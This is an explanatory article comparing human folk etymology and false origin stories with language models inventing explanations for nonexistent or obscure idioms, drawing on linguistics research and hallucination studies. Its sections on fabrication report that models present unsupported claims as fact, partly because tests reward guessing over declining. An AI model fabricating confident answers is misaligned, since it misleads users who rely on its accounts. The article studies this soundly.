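# Explanations Built from the Parts of an Expression: Folk Etymology and Fabrication by Language Models

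## Idioms, folk etymology and invented explanations

A folk etymology arises when people make sense of an unfamiliar word or phrase through familiar words that resemble it. English speakers did this when they turned "asparagus" into "sparrowgrass". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do something that looks similar. When a user asks about an expression that does not exist, a model will often give a fluent explanation based on the ordinary meanings of its words. Google's search answers did this in 2025 with a made-up proverb about licking a badger twice. How alike the two really are depends partly on the facts and partly on what "alike" means. Addressing both questions requires terms from linguistics and AI research, and researchers use some of these terms in nearly opposite senses.

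### Meaning from parts

Most phrases need no explanation, because anyone who knows the words can work out what the phrase means. A meaning is compositional if a reader can work it out from the words and the way they combine. *Compositionality* (Nefdt and Potts, 2024) gives the example "the kitten sleeps quietly". The meanings of "the" and "kitten" combine, as do those of "sleeps" and "quietly", and the two results together give the meaning of the sentence. The way words combine matters as much as the words themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), "big dogs and cats" can mean that both animals are big or that only the dogs are.

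People can understand sentences they have never met before, which is the usual argument that the meaning of a sentence is built at least partly from the meanings of its words and how they are combined. Someone who knows what "the kitten sleeps" means and knows the word "puppy" also understands "the puppy sleeps" without being taught it. The same ability lets people read any grammatical string of known words literally, including a saying that nobody has ever used. But they cannot use it to tell whether the saying also has a conventional meaning, one that speakers have settled on and a newcomer has to learn.

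### Idioms

An idiom is a fixed expression whose conventional meaning does not follow, or follows only partly, from its words. "Kick the bucket" means "die", which a learner could not work out from "kick" and "bucket". The equivalent idioms in Polish and French translate literally as "kick the calendar" and "break one's pipe". The exact words usually matter too. Sailer (2024) points out in *Idioms* that "kick the pail" does not mean "die", although a pail is a bucket.

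Once a speaker knows that "spill the beans" means "reveal a secret", they can match "spill" with revealing and "the beans" with the secret. In *Idioms*, Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994) used cases like this to divide idioms into two kinds. They objected that linguists of the time commonly treated every idiom as non-compositional. They argued that the meaning of "pull strings" is conventional but its parts still belong to particular words, while the meanings of "kick the bucket" and "saw logs" (to snore) belong only to the whole phrase.

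The division has some grammatical support. "The beans were spilled" keeps its idiomatic sense, while "the bucket was kicked" mostly suggests an actual bucket. People can also modify part of a divisible idiom, as in Nefdt and Potts's example "pull legal strings", where "legal" describes the influence and not any string. But there are exceptions. Sailer cites an attested English sentence, "you never know when the bucket will be kicked", and notes that in German and Dutch even idioms like "kick the bucket" move around freely in the sentence. The grammar of an idiom is therefore evidence about how its meaning divides, but weaker evidence than linguists first thought.

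Transparency is how much sense an expression's meaning seems to make given its words, as judged by a speaker or a model. It is separate from whether the parts of the expression line up with parts of its meaning. No word in "saw logs" corresponds to a piece of "snore", but sawing sounds a bit like snoring, and Sailer writes that for some speakers this is enough to make the idiom transparent. An idiom without any such link is opaque. Transparency is therefore a judgement that can differ from one person to the next and can be mistaken about history.

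Sailer links "pull strings" to the image of a puppeteer working puppets. Explaining the idiom to a learner this way is a parts-based explanation, which is an account of an expression's meaning or origin built from the ordinary meanings of its words or word-parts. Such an explanation may well be right, but it comes easily because the person giving it already knows what the expression means. In "spill the beans", for example, "the beans" suggests a secret only to somebody who knows the idiom. A learner who doesn't know it could just as reasonably conclude from the words that spilling beans means wasting food or ruining a plan.

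### Folk etymology and false origin stories

Linguists use the term reanalysis when people give a word or phrase an internal structure different from its historical one. Folk etymology is reanalysis of an unfamiliar form through similar familiar ones, and it may change the form itself. For example, "asparagus", which goes back to Greek and has no parts that an English speaker would recognise, became "sparrowgrass", which is made of two familiar words. People who said "sparrowgrass" did not necessarily believe that the plant had any connection with sparrows.

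A false origin story is a popular but wrong account of where an expression comes from, and it does not change the expression's form. One such story traces "spill the beans" to an ancient method of voting, in which voters dropped beans into a jar and a clumsy person could reveal the result by knocking it over. However, the earliest records of the phrase in its present sense date from the early twentieth century.

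Many writers use "folk etymology" for both changed forms and false origin stories, which is unfortunate because the two leave different evidence. A changed form appears in old texts, where historians can date it. A false story leaves the expression unchanged, so historians check it by looking for attestation, meaning dated records of the expression in actual use, and seeing whether the dates fit. For the voting story about the beans, the dates are off by many centuries. A language model that explains a saying normally leaves its wording unchanged, so in this respect its output is closer to the voting story than to "sparrowgrass".

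### How a language model produces an explanation

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model learns these probabilities in training, which begins with predicting the next word in huge amounts of writing. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, that writing isn't labeled true or false. The effect of this depends on what the model has to learn. Large models rarely get spelling or matching brackets wrong, because these follow consistent patterns. But a pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen the date can't work it out.

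Reference works explain idioms in very regular wording (the phrase means this, it dates from then, it refers to such a custom), which a model can learn thoroughly. The origin of a particular idiom is closer to an arbitrary fact, like a pet's birthday, that can't be inferred from patterns. A model may therefore have learned the wording but not the origin, and its explanation will read just as smoothly as if it had learned both, so fluency does not show that the model recalled anything. Fluency was at least a rough guide with older, weaker systems because, as Alansari and Luqman (2025) observe in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, those systems' false output was often plain nonsense and so easier to catch.

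A model that doesn't know an answer can decline to give one, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing discourage this. Most tests count only right answers, so a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" has none. According to OpenAI, two of its 2025 models differed widely in how often they declined to answer on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The two got about the same number right, so most of the difference in errors came from how often they declined.

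### Fabrication, hallucination and confabulation

Fabrication is content that a model presents as fact although nothing it learned or was given supports it. This definition excludes two things that people often include. The first is a guess presented as a guess, such as one introduced with "this does not seem to be an established saying, but it might mean the following". The second is a human error that the model repeats from its training text, which is probably where it gets the false bean-voting story. The definition does not require an intention to deceive, although the word hints at one in ordinary English.

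"Hallucination" is the more common word and a much looser one. Alansari and Luqman define it as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence, which also covers the repeated story. They treat "factual fabrication" as one subtype and give the example of a model that names a Sarah Collins as the first person to travel to Mars. Other authors define hallucination differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought that hallucination should be distinguished from answers in which the model admits doubt, and four said they had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 40% of researchers preferred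 the word "fabrication".

"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes patients with brain damage who fill gaps in memory with false accounts, without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) says the word is popular in writing about AI partly because, unlike "hallucination", it does not suggest that a model has sensory experiences, and partly because it signals the absence of malice, though according to the same paper many researchers use the two words interchangeably.

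Confabulation also has a narrower technical sense. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the word for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random choice of tokens. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a common misconception. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* follows this usage and gives "fabrication" as another name for confabulation in short question answering.

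Kim and colleagues use the word almost the other way round, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They put a question to a model in many equivalent wordings and under several settings. If any version brings out the correct answer, they class the original error as a "semantic illusion", after the people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, while knowing perfectly well that it was Noah. If no version does, and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. The two definitions agree on only one of these cases:

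| What happens when the user asks again | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary, some of them right | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| Answers vary, all of them wrong | confabulation | confabulation |
| The same wrong answer returns each time | consistent error, not confabulation | confabulation |

Farquhar and colleagues' narrower sense of confabulation is more useful here because anyone can check for it by asking the same question again and seeing whether the answer changes. In an example from OpenAI's post, a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong. An invented explanation of a saying might not vary like this, because the familiar words in the saying may well push the model towards the same reading each time. An explanation that stayed the same would be a fabrication but not a confabulation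 in the narrow sense.

### Three senses of "the same way"

The claim that language models invent explanations in the same way as people could mean any of the following:

- People and models give the same product, a fluent account made of familiar parts.
- They do so under the same conditions, when an expression is opaque but has parts that they recognise.
- The same process produces the account, inside the speaker and inside the model.

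The claim about the product is the easiest to support, since it requires only comparing the explanations themselves, but it is the least informative about causes. Suppose one person invents the bean-voting story, another reads it in a book and repeats it, and a model reproduces it from its training text. All three accounts could match word for word. Farquhar and colleagues likewise warn that errors with a similar "symptom" can have different mechanisms.

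To find out when people and models invent explanations, someone has to vary the expressions and see which ones prompt an invented explanation, ideally using the same expressions for both. Even the simple cases differ. Speakers who called asparagus "sparrowgrass" knew what the vegetable was but lacked a word for it with recognisable parts. A made-up proverb has familiar words but no conventional meaning. A real idiom of unknown origin falls in between, with familiar words and a known meaning but no known history. People and models that behave similarly in one of these cases may still differ in the others.

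The process that produced an explanation is the hardest thing to determine. Nefdt and Potts draw a distinction about compositional meaning that also applies to explanations of idioms. People might compute the meaning of a phrase from its parts, the phrase might merely allow such an analysis, or people might merely behave as if they had computed it. "Better late than never" makes sense word by word, but a speaker may have memorised it whole. Similarly, an explanation that mentions every word of an idiom may come from somebody who worked through the words or from somebody who remembered the explanation. To distinguish these possibilities in people, psychologists can vary what their subjects already know or time their responses. In models, researchers can measure the internal activity and alter it to see whether the answer changes. Asking the speaker or the model how it arrived at the explanation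 is a poor substitute, because the reply may itself be made up.

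## What the history of words records

Dated spellings let historians follow a folk etymology through the centuries, even if nobody at the time remarked on the change.

### How a word gets a new structure

A folk etymology usually starts with a word in which speakers recognise only some of the parts, or none. The word may be a borrowing, or an old compound whose parts have died out as separate words. Somebody hears a familiar word in it and either replaces the obscure part with that word or divides the whole at a different point. If enough people copy the result, it becomes the normal form.

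*Hebamme*, the standard German word for a midwife, is a product of folk etymology. In Old High German, the earliest written stage of German, the word was *hevianna*, which Rosemeyer (2018), in *Refunctionalization and Usage Frequency*, translates as "old woman who lifts a child". Speakers could still recognise the first part, which comes from the verb *heben*, "lift", but even specialists don't know the origin or exact meaning of *-anna*. Later speakers replaced *-anna* with *Amme*, "nurse", which sounds similar and suits the job.

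English speakers could recognize less in "asparagus", but without its first vowel it begins much like "sparrow" and ends somewhat like "grass". Turning it into "sparrowgrass" therefore took only small changes in sound. The new form never fully displaced "asparagus", which is the standard word again, but it survives in dialect.

"Hamburger" got a new structure without changing in sound. It was originally Hamburg plus -er, like "Londoner". Americans came to divide it into "ham" and "burger", probably partly because ham is a meat, although a hamburger contains no ham. Both divisions sound and look the same, so nobody could have detected the new one from the word itself. The evidence is "cheeseburger", which makes sense only if the people who coined it already treated "burger" as a separate part. They may have been dividing the word that way for years before anyone needed a name for a hamburger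 with cheese.

Danish place names show the intermediate stages better than most words do, because clerks wrote them down century after century. Dalberg (2008), in *Name and Place*, traces the name Vindbyholt back to 1387, when it was *Windebotheholt* and contained a word for a booth or hut. That part of the name had little stress and wore down, and a sixteenth-century document has *Vinndebeholltt*. By then the remaining "be" could just as well have come from *by*, "village", and the name now contains *by*. The word for a booth was still in ordinary use, but people could no longer recognise it in this name.

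Speakers are much more likely to reanalyse an expression when they don't recognise one of its parts, but they have sometimes replaced familiar words too. Dalberg lists names in which this happened, such as Ålund, where *land* became *lund* ("grove").

### Do speakers want an explanation?

The term "folk etymology" suggests that ordinary people are trying to work out where a word came from, and many linguists have described the process that way. Kleparski's *Folk Etymology* (2019) reports that linguists usually attribute it to a natural wish to escape the illogical and obscure, and cites Rundblad and Kronenfeld's *Folk-etymology* (2000) as an example. Dalberg quotes another definition, by the name scholar W. F. H. Nicolaisen, in which the aim is "to give or restore meaning to the meaningless".

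Martin Maiden, a linguist at Oxford, rejected this in *Lexical nonsense and morphological sense* (2008). Rosemeyer quotes his claim that speakers do not want to explain a word's meaning but "to give it a familiar inner structure". For example, Maiden, as a native speaker, hears "butter" as the first part of "butterfly", though butter has nothing to do with the word's meaning. On this view, a long, strange word becomes easier to handle once it consists of familiar pieces, even if the pieces make no sense together.

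The parts of a word reshaped by folk etymology often add up to nonsense. *Folk etymology and contamination in the Romance languages* (Maiden, 2020) gives the example of French *beaupré*, the spar that sticks out from the front of a sailing ship. The word possibly comes from English "bowsprit", but it looks like "beautiful meadow". Danish speakers turned *kamilleblomst*, "camomile flower", into *kamelblomst*, "camel flower". If speakers were trying to explain these words, the explanations they accepted were very poor.

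Some of the Danish village names are even less likely to have changed because speakers wanted to explain them. The name *Synderlyugh*, recorded in 1325, contained an old word for a swamp. It had become *Sønderleff* by 1508 and is now Sønderlev. According to Dalberg, *-lev* was no longer a living word by that time. Speakers knew it only as an ending of many village names. The change made the name look more like a village name, but it can't have helped anybody understand what the name meant.

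Other changes suit the meaning rather well. Danes have turned *universitet* into *undervisitet*, which contains *undervise* ("teach"), and *champignon* into *svampignon*, which contains *svamp* ("mushroom"). Dalberg accepts that an association of ideas can influence which familiar word people choose. Rosemeyer argues that a familiar piece also adds its meaning to the new word, whatever the speaker intended. *Hebamme* now contains "nurse", and Rosemeyer cites experiments in which people seem to process the "butter" in "butterfly" as the ordinary word, including its meaning.

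To settle how much meaning matters, researchers would need to count how often the new piece suits the meaning and compare that with how often a similar-sounding word would suit it by chance. More examples will not settle the question, since both sides can keep finding them. So far, the evidence favours Maiden on the main point. The new piece clearly does not have to fit the meaning well, though a good fit probably helps when speakers have several similar words to choose from.

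Dalberg goes further and doubts that speakers mean to change the word at all. Listeners match what they hear to patterns they know and repeat what they think they heard, without noticing the difference. The parish of Hjortdal was *Hiortils* in 1458, from words for "stag" and "neck". People usually said the name together with *sogn*, "parish", and listeners took the final *s* of the name for the beginning of *sogn*. That left something like *Hjortel*, which they turned into *Hjortdal*, with *dal*, "valley". People make this mistake while listening to connected speech, not while thinking about a name's history. Merriam-Webster's *'Muskrat,' 'Helpmate,' and 6 More Folk Etymologies* likewise describes the change from French *chaise longue* to "chaise lounge" as unintentional.

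Kleparski points to other possible motives, including ideology and a wish not to sound provincial. In Denmark, several streams called *Fulebæk*, "foul brook", became *Fuglebæk*, "bird brook". The people living nearby may have disliked the word "foul" or slipped into a more familiar word without thinking, and the written forms would look the same either way.

A model that answers a question about a saying is explaining something, which the people who first said "sparrowgrass" were not doing if Maiden and Dalberg are right. This is a second reason, besides the unchanged wording, to compare models with people who tell stories about where words come from.

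### False origin stories

According to a popular story, "snob" comes from the Latin *sine nobilitate*, "without nobility". Oxford students from ordinary families supposedly had to write this beside their names, and it was soon shortened to *s.nob.* The actual source is an English word for a cobbler. Baglioni (2025), in *False etimologie*, explains that university students used it as slang for a coarse, lower-class person and later for somebody who pretended to be an aristocrat. The story is therefore about right on the slang word's early meaning, despite giving the wrong source. It had no effect on the word's spelling or pronunciation.

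In 2003 the linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann proposed separate names for false etymologies that produce a new form and those that don't. He calls a story like the one about "snob" a derivational-only popular etymology, because it offers only a derivation. He calls one that leads people to create a new form a generative popular etymology. "Welsh rarebit" is probably an example of the second kind. The earliest known mention of the dish, from 1725, calls it "Welsh rabbit", presumably as a joke, since the dish is cheese on toast. In 1785 the lexicographer Francis Grose explained the name as "a Welch rare bit", and "rarebit" became common only afterwards.

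A story can move from one of Zuckermann's categories to the other. Many French speakers connect *péage*, "toll", with *payer*, "pay", although it comes from the Latin *pedaticum*. For most, the belief has no effect on the word, but Baglioni cites a report that younger speakers tend to pronounce it as if it were *payage*, and some people now spell it that way. A changed form can also produce a story. The Italian island of Ventotene was once called Pandateria. Speakers reshaped the name under the influence of *vento*, "wind", which made it possible to claim that it came from *vento tène*, "it has wind".

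"Sparrowgrass" is hard to place in either category. It is a new form, but it counts as generative only if its first users had some belief about the origin of "asparagus", and Dalberg doubts that they did.

Baglioni collected a few dozen false origins, mainly for Italian, French and Spanish words. He found most of them by chance and online, and he warns that the collection isn't representative. People use the same few techniques repeatedly. They split a word into a phrase, treat it as an acronym, cut off something that looks like a prefix or suffix, or equate it with a similar word in another language. According to one story, the Spanish drink *horchata* got its name in 1238, when King James I of Aragon had just conquered Valencia. A local girl gave him a cup and he cried "*Açò és or, xata!*", "This is gold, girl!" The name really comes from a Latin word for a barley drink. Italians can still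 hear *orzo*, "barley", in their version of the word, *orzata*, but Spanish lost the Latin word for barley, so *horchata* has no related words in Spanish.

These storytellers can invent things that someone who only reshapes a word cannot. *Grattachecca* is a Roman dessert of grated ice with syrup. The first half obviously comes from *grattare*, "grate", but *checca* makes no sense there. A story that circulates online explains it by saying that *checca* used to mean a large block of ice. Baglioni notes that no record of Roman dialect has the word in that sense. No similar-sounding word for ice prompted the idea either. Whoever came up with the story seems to have started from what the dessert is and made up a meaning for *checca* to match. This is very close to fabrication by a model, because the claim that lacks evidence is exactly the one that would make the explanation work.

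People also tell these stories about words whose origins are plain. Any Italian can see that *panettone*, the Christmas cake, is *pane*, "bread", with two common endings, yet a popular story traces it to a Milanese baker called Toni and his *pan de Toni*. Nobody seems to tell such stories about the Italian words for "house" or "tree", whose origins most speakers don't know. Baglioni concludes that most false origins come mainly from the wish for an interesting, funny or instructive history, and only secondarily from the need to make sense of an obscure word. People therefore choose words for things they care about. Some may not believe the stories they tell. Baglioni suggests that people often repeat the one about *horchata* because they enjoy it, while those who repeat the one about "snob" are probably sincere.

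A false story can also change which words people use. Brazilians call a bedside table a *criado-mudo*, "mute servant", a translation of the English "dumbwaiter". According to a widespread story, the name refers to enslaved Africans whom Europeans forced to stand silently beside their beds all night. Baglioni finds the story historically implausible and says there is no record of the practice. But advertisers increasingly avoid the word and use a phrase meaning "bedside table" instead. The story may end up removing *criado-mudo* from ordinary use without having changed its form, a result that fits neither of Zuckermann's two categories.

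### Eggcorns and the mistakes of scholars

In September 2003 the linguist Mark Liberman wrote on the blog Language Log about a woman who had written "egg corn" for "acorn". The existing terms didn't quite fit, because this was one person's version rather than an established form. His colleague Geoffrey Pullum suggested calling such cases eggcorns. Other examples are "old-timers' disease" for "Alzheimer's disease" and "baited breath" for "bated breath". An eggcorn goes through the same stages as a folk etymology, except that the community may never adopt it.

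Linguists can study eggcorns closer to the moment of invention than they can *Hebamme*, because the person who invented one may still be alive to ask. Eggcorns are less useful for deciding between Maiden and his opponents. An eggcorn, as usually defined, has to make some sense in its context, so a collection of eggcorns leaves out anything like "camel flower". Many eggcorns also can't be detected in speech. "Free reign" sounds exactly like "free rein", so nobody will notice that a speaker is thinking of kings until the speaker writes the phrase down.

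Educated people make the same kinds of mistake, and theirs are more likely to end up in official spelling. A valley near Roskilde in Denmark was called *Ærtedalen*, "the pea valley". In the seventeenth century the scholar Ole Worm and others explained the name as a reference to a goddess called Hertha, and the valley has been *Herthadalen* ever since. French scholars of the late Middle Ages wrote *savoir*, "know", as *sçavoir* because they believed it came from the Latin *scire*, but it comes from *sapere*. Dalberg sees little more than a difference of degree between the false etymologies of ordinary people and those of educated people, and includes some suggestions by professional scholars of names.

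One reason is that for most of history nobody had a reliable method. *The two senses of etymology* argues that historical linguistics as a science is little more than two centuries old. Before that, even the best scholars worked much like the people who tell the story about "snob". Plato's *Cratylus* derives *aletheia*, the Greek word for truth, from *theia ale*, "divine wandering". One Roman etymology derives *canis*, "dog", from *non canendo*, "not singing", because a dog does not sing.

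Baglioni found that most of the modern techniques have close counterparts in ancient and medieval scholarship. He doubts that today's storytellers inherited them, since it is hard to say who would have passed them on. Similar methods also appear in the Hebrew Bible and in a nineteenth-century Javanese book that explains the name of Java. He therefore suggests that people everywhere tend to take words apart in these few ways. That would matter for the comparison with models, because a model learns from human writing and could have picked up the techniques directly from it. But a handful of examples from distant languages is weak evidence for a universal tendency, and Baglioni himself is cautious about it.

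### How linguists test an origin

A good etymology has to account for every stage between the old word and the new one. Durkin (2009), in *The Oxford Guide to Etymology*, illustrates this with "friar". The Latin *frater*, "brother", became *frere* in Old French, and a French text from 842 has the intermediate form *fradre*. English borrowed *frere* in the Middle Ages, and it later became "friar". The narrower English meaning also makes sense, because the French word meant both a brother and a member of a religious order, and English already had "brother" and had little use for another word for the first meaning.

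Linguists can check changes in sound because when a sound changes in a language, it normally changes in every word where it occurs in the same surroundings. Related languages therefore differ in consistent ways. English has *f* where Latin has *p*, as in "foot" and *pes* or "father" and *pater*, and it has *h* where Latin has *c*, as in "hundred" and *centum*. Similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether words are related. Latin *cura* looks like English "care" and means the same thing, but an English word inherited from the same source should begin with *h*. Durkin confirms that the two are unrelated.

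The story that "butterfly" is really "flutter by" with the first sounds swapped, which Baglioni lists among English false etymologies, fails every check that linguists would normally make:

- **Dated records.** Old English texts from about a thousand years ago already have the name, as *buttorfleoge*. Any swap must have happened before then. (Dated records like these can also serve to check what a language model says about a word.)
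- **Sound change.** The swap works today because "fly" and "by" rhyme. In Old English the insect was *fleoge* and "by" was *bi*, which did not rhyme. They came to do so only through later changes in pronunciation.
- **Related words.** Dutch has *botervlieg* and German has *Butterfliege*, which are made up of the Dutch and German words for "butter" and "fly". A play on the English words "flutter by" would not explain those.

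These checks show that the name contains "butter" and "fly", but not what butter has to do with the insect. Word Histories' *the changing identities of the butterfly* (2017) gives the colour of the most common species as the most likely reason, and mentions another suggestion, that the dust on the wings feels creamy. A parent quoted in Language Log's *"Butterfly" words as a source of etymological confusion* had read that the insect's droppings look like butter.

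The linguist Oehl doubted that the word "butterfly" originally contained "butter". According to Oxford University Press's blog (2007), he thought that speakers of many languages first named the butterfly with a repeated syllable and later reshaped these names to resemble familiar words. Russian speakers came to associate *babochka* with *baba*, "old woman", and stories of witches who steal milk followed. Old English did have another name of this repeating kind, *fifalde*. But Oehl's theory needs many exceptions and mixed types to cover all the names he collected, which makes it hard to test. If he was right, "butterfly" is itself a folk etymology that arose before anyone wrote the word down.

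Linguists can reject an origin without having a better one. The French word *bistro* supposedly comes from Cossack soldiers in Paris in 1814, who shouted *bystro*, "quickly", at the innkeepers. The first known records of the word date from the 1880s, some seventy years later, and its real origin is still uncertain. For this reason Baglioni defines a false etymology by how it was reached, not by whether it is correct. Professional etymologists are sometimes wrong too, but they propose origins that evidence could refute, whereas the only thing to check in the Cossack story is the resemblance between two words.

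### What the written record leaves out

Historians nearly always encounter a reanalysis after it has happened. For place names, Dalberg says, information about the circumstances is extremely rare, and it is often unclear whether the local people or a clerk made the change. Sometimes the sources contain a hint. One source, from 1844, spells the village name Mørkøv as *Mørkiøb*, as if it ended in a word for "purchase". No other source has this form, so the writer probably invented it. The town of Rungsted was *Runæstigh* in 1346. Clerks were already writing it with *-sted*, "place", in the seventeenth century, while an older local pronunciation still matched the medieval form, so the townspeople seem to have taken the change from the spelling.

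Some changes that look like reanalyses have other causes. The name Bolsbanke was originally *Boesbanke*, and Dalberg thinks the *l* probably comes from a misprint on a map. In other names, ordinary sound changes happened to produce something that looks like a familiar word. A historian with only the first and last spellings could easily mistake these changes for folk etymologies.

The bigger problem is that the record mostly contains successful reinterpretations. *Hebamme* is in the dictionaries because millions of people adopted it. If other German speakers tried to make sense of *-anna* in other ways, their attempts were lost. Nor did anyone write down the times when a person found nothing familiar in an obscure word and learned it as it was. These may well have been the great majority, since every language has many borrowed words that nobody has reshaped.

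The history of words shows that people invent a structure or a story when they meet something obscure, and what the results look like, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers have to ask everyone about the same words and count refusals too, as Rosemeyer did with a questionnaire on false origins for Spanish words.

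## Experiments on how people explain idioms and word origins

### Judging invented word origins

Rosemeyer gave Spanish speakers 30 Spanish words, each paired with a second word, and asked whether the first could possibly come from the second. Participants could answer yes, no, or that they didn't know one of the words. Rosemeyer told them that some of the suggested origins were correct, but had invented all of them, looking for pairs that were plausible in both sound and meaning. For *cerveza* ("beer"), a Celtic word, the suggested source was *hervir* ("boil"). For *bochorno* ("extreme heat"), which comes from the Latin name of a south wind, it was *horno* ("oven"). Other pairs took more imagination to connect, such as *iguana* and *guante* ("glove").

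Rosemeyer recruited participants through Facebook and classes in Barcelona and Madrid, and most had a university education. Rosemeyer excluded 11 people who weren't native speakers, which left 56, and then estimated how much each property of the words and of the participants changed the odds of a "yes" with the other properties held constant.

Participants accepted an invented origin more readily when the proposed source was a common word. The odds of acceptance were 1.46 times as high for a source word one standard deviation more frequent than average. The estimates imply that a woman under 20 with no training in linguistics would accept an average pair of word and proposed source about 50% of the time, and about 59% of the time if the source word were one standard deviation more frequent. With training in linguistics, she would accept the average pair only about 35% of the time. Rosemeyer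 suggests that common words have an advantage because they come to mind more easily.

Participants were also more willing to accept an origin when the word was long, and less willing when its proposed source was long. Rosemeyer thinks they knew, perhaps only intuitively, that a derived word is usually longer than the word it comes from. But for long words they preferred a long source, possibly because the two looked more alike.

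Rosemeyer had also expected people to accept false origins more often for rare words, since folk etymology tends to affect words with parts that speakers no longer recognise. But word frequency made almost no difference (odds ratio of 1.07 per standard deviation, p = .243). Rosemeyer attributes this to the questionnaire, which made participants consider word origins. Spanish speakers can order a *cerveza* all their lives without wondering where the word comes from, but the participants had to judge 30 origins in about ten minutes. The answers therefore show which false origins people prefer, but not when people start looking for an origin. Asking a chatbot about a saying similarly prompts it to give an explanation. Rosemeyer also discarded every "I don't know the word" answer, which removed some of the obscure words that the hypothesis was about.

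Rosemeyer excluded one of the 30 words, *mañana* ("morning" or "tomorrow"), from the analysis. It was by far the most frequent word, and its invented source, *año* ("year"), was by far the most frequent source. This one pair produced a correlation of .79 between the frequencies of words and sources across the whole list, which made it impossible to separate their effects. Without *mañana*, the correlation disappeared. The published count of answers is 1,629, but 56 people judging the remaining 29 words could have given at most 1,624.

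The effect of frequency is also less certain than its p value, below .001, suggests. Rosemeyer's statistical model allowed for some participants saying yes more readily than others, but not for some word pairs being more convincing than others for reasons the model left out. Frequency varies only from word to word, so the evidence for its effect is closer to 29 observations than to 1,600. A few common source words that happened to be especially good matches could have produced much of the effect. Rosemeyer had no measure of how similar the paired words were in sound or meaning, and gives this as a likely reason the model predicted individual answers only moderately well.

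Participants with no idea where an expression came from might well have said yes half the time, so an acceptance rate near 50% doesn't mean that people believe half of what they hear about words. They had reason to think that some of the origins were right, and were asked only whether each was possible. The study also couldn't test whether people can tell true origins from false ones, because it included no true ones. Rosemeyer left them out to keep the results simple to interpret, and recommends including them in later studies.

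### Learning the wrong meaning

Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly had already found a way to compare true and false accounts of what idioms mean, though not of where they come from. They taught different people different meanings for the same idiom. English speakers cannot forget what a current idiom like "spill the beans" means, so Keysar and Bly chose idioms that had dropped out of the language, such as "the goose hangs high", which used to mean that the future looks good.

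In Keysar and Bly's experiment, published in 1995 as *Intuitions of the transparency of idioms*, one group learned this meaning and another learned that the phrase meant that the future looks gloomy. Keysar and Bly then asked both groups which meaning a listener who had never learned the phrase would be more likely to give it. According to *Illusion of Transparency*, an online essay that made the experiment widely known, each group expected the listener to arrive at the meaning it had learned.

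Both groups could understandably have felt they were right. A goose hanging high might be a well-stocked larder or a dinner that nobody can reach. Each account uses every important word in the phrase, and neither is obviously better. People who have learned only one meaning have no reason to think of the other account, so they take the one that comes to mind as a sign that the words suggest the meaning they learned. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by giving it the opposite meaning and seeing whether it explains that one just as well.

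To answer the question about the listener, participants had to set aside something they had just learned, which people find hard in other situations too. *Illusion of Transparency* describes a related experiment in which participants knew what a man wanted to convey to a woman. They behaved as if she would see his intention simply because he had it.

Keysar and Bly were arguing against a linguistic theory that George Lakoff and Mark Johnson proposed in 1980. It holds that many figurative expressions come from conceptual metaphors, which are habits of thinking of one kind of thing in terms of another. "Food for thought", "smell fishy" and "on the back burner" would all reflect a habit of thinking of ideas as food. If that is right, an idiom can make sense to people because they already had the metaphor in mind before they learned the idiom. Linguists could then use the feeling that an idiom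 makes sense as evidence about how people think. Keysar and Bly replied in *Swimming against the current* (1999) that idioms cannot be evidence for conceptual metaphors, even in principle, because learning one meaning makes it seem transparent and hides other possible meanings. The feeling that an idiom makes sense would therefore arise with or without an underlying metaphor.

Obsolete idioms may be a poor sample, though. "The goose hangs high" could have died out partly because it made so little sense, in which case people would depend on whatever meaning they were taught. Barbara Malt and Brianna Eiter avoided this problem in *Even with a green card, you can be put out to pasture and still have to work* (2004) by teaching current idioms to non-native speakers of English. Some of the meanings were true and others were false. Here too, the meaning people had learned came to seem more sensible,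 so the effect does not depend on an idiom having died out.

Malt and Eiter connect their results with hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how easily they could have predicted it. After an election, the signs of the result seem obvious, and the signs that pointed to the other candidate are hard to recall. With an idiom, the meaning corresponds to the outcome and the words correspond to the signs. Someone who knows the meaning searches the words for anything that leads to it, finds something, and concludes that the meaning could have been worked out from the words all along.

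Hindsight would also help explain why false origin stories convince people. Whoever made up the voting story about "spill the beans" knew what the phrase meant and built the story to fit. People who hear the story know the meaning too, so it seems to them that they could have predicted it from the story.

### Agreement about transparency

If people can find either of two opposite meanings transparent, their sense of transparency may be arbitrary. Ramonda (2017) investigated this in *The role of encyclopedic world knowledge in semantic transparency intuitions of idioms* by asking 15 native English speakers to rate the transparency of 222 metaphorical idioms and explain their ratings for 30 of them. Ramonda then looked at what idiom dictionaries say about origins, and concluded that people draw on what they know about the world to judge transparency, so their judgements are not arbitrary. For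 instance, "show someone the ropes" makes more sense to a person who knows that new sailors had to learn what each rope on a ship was for.

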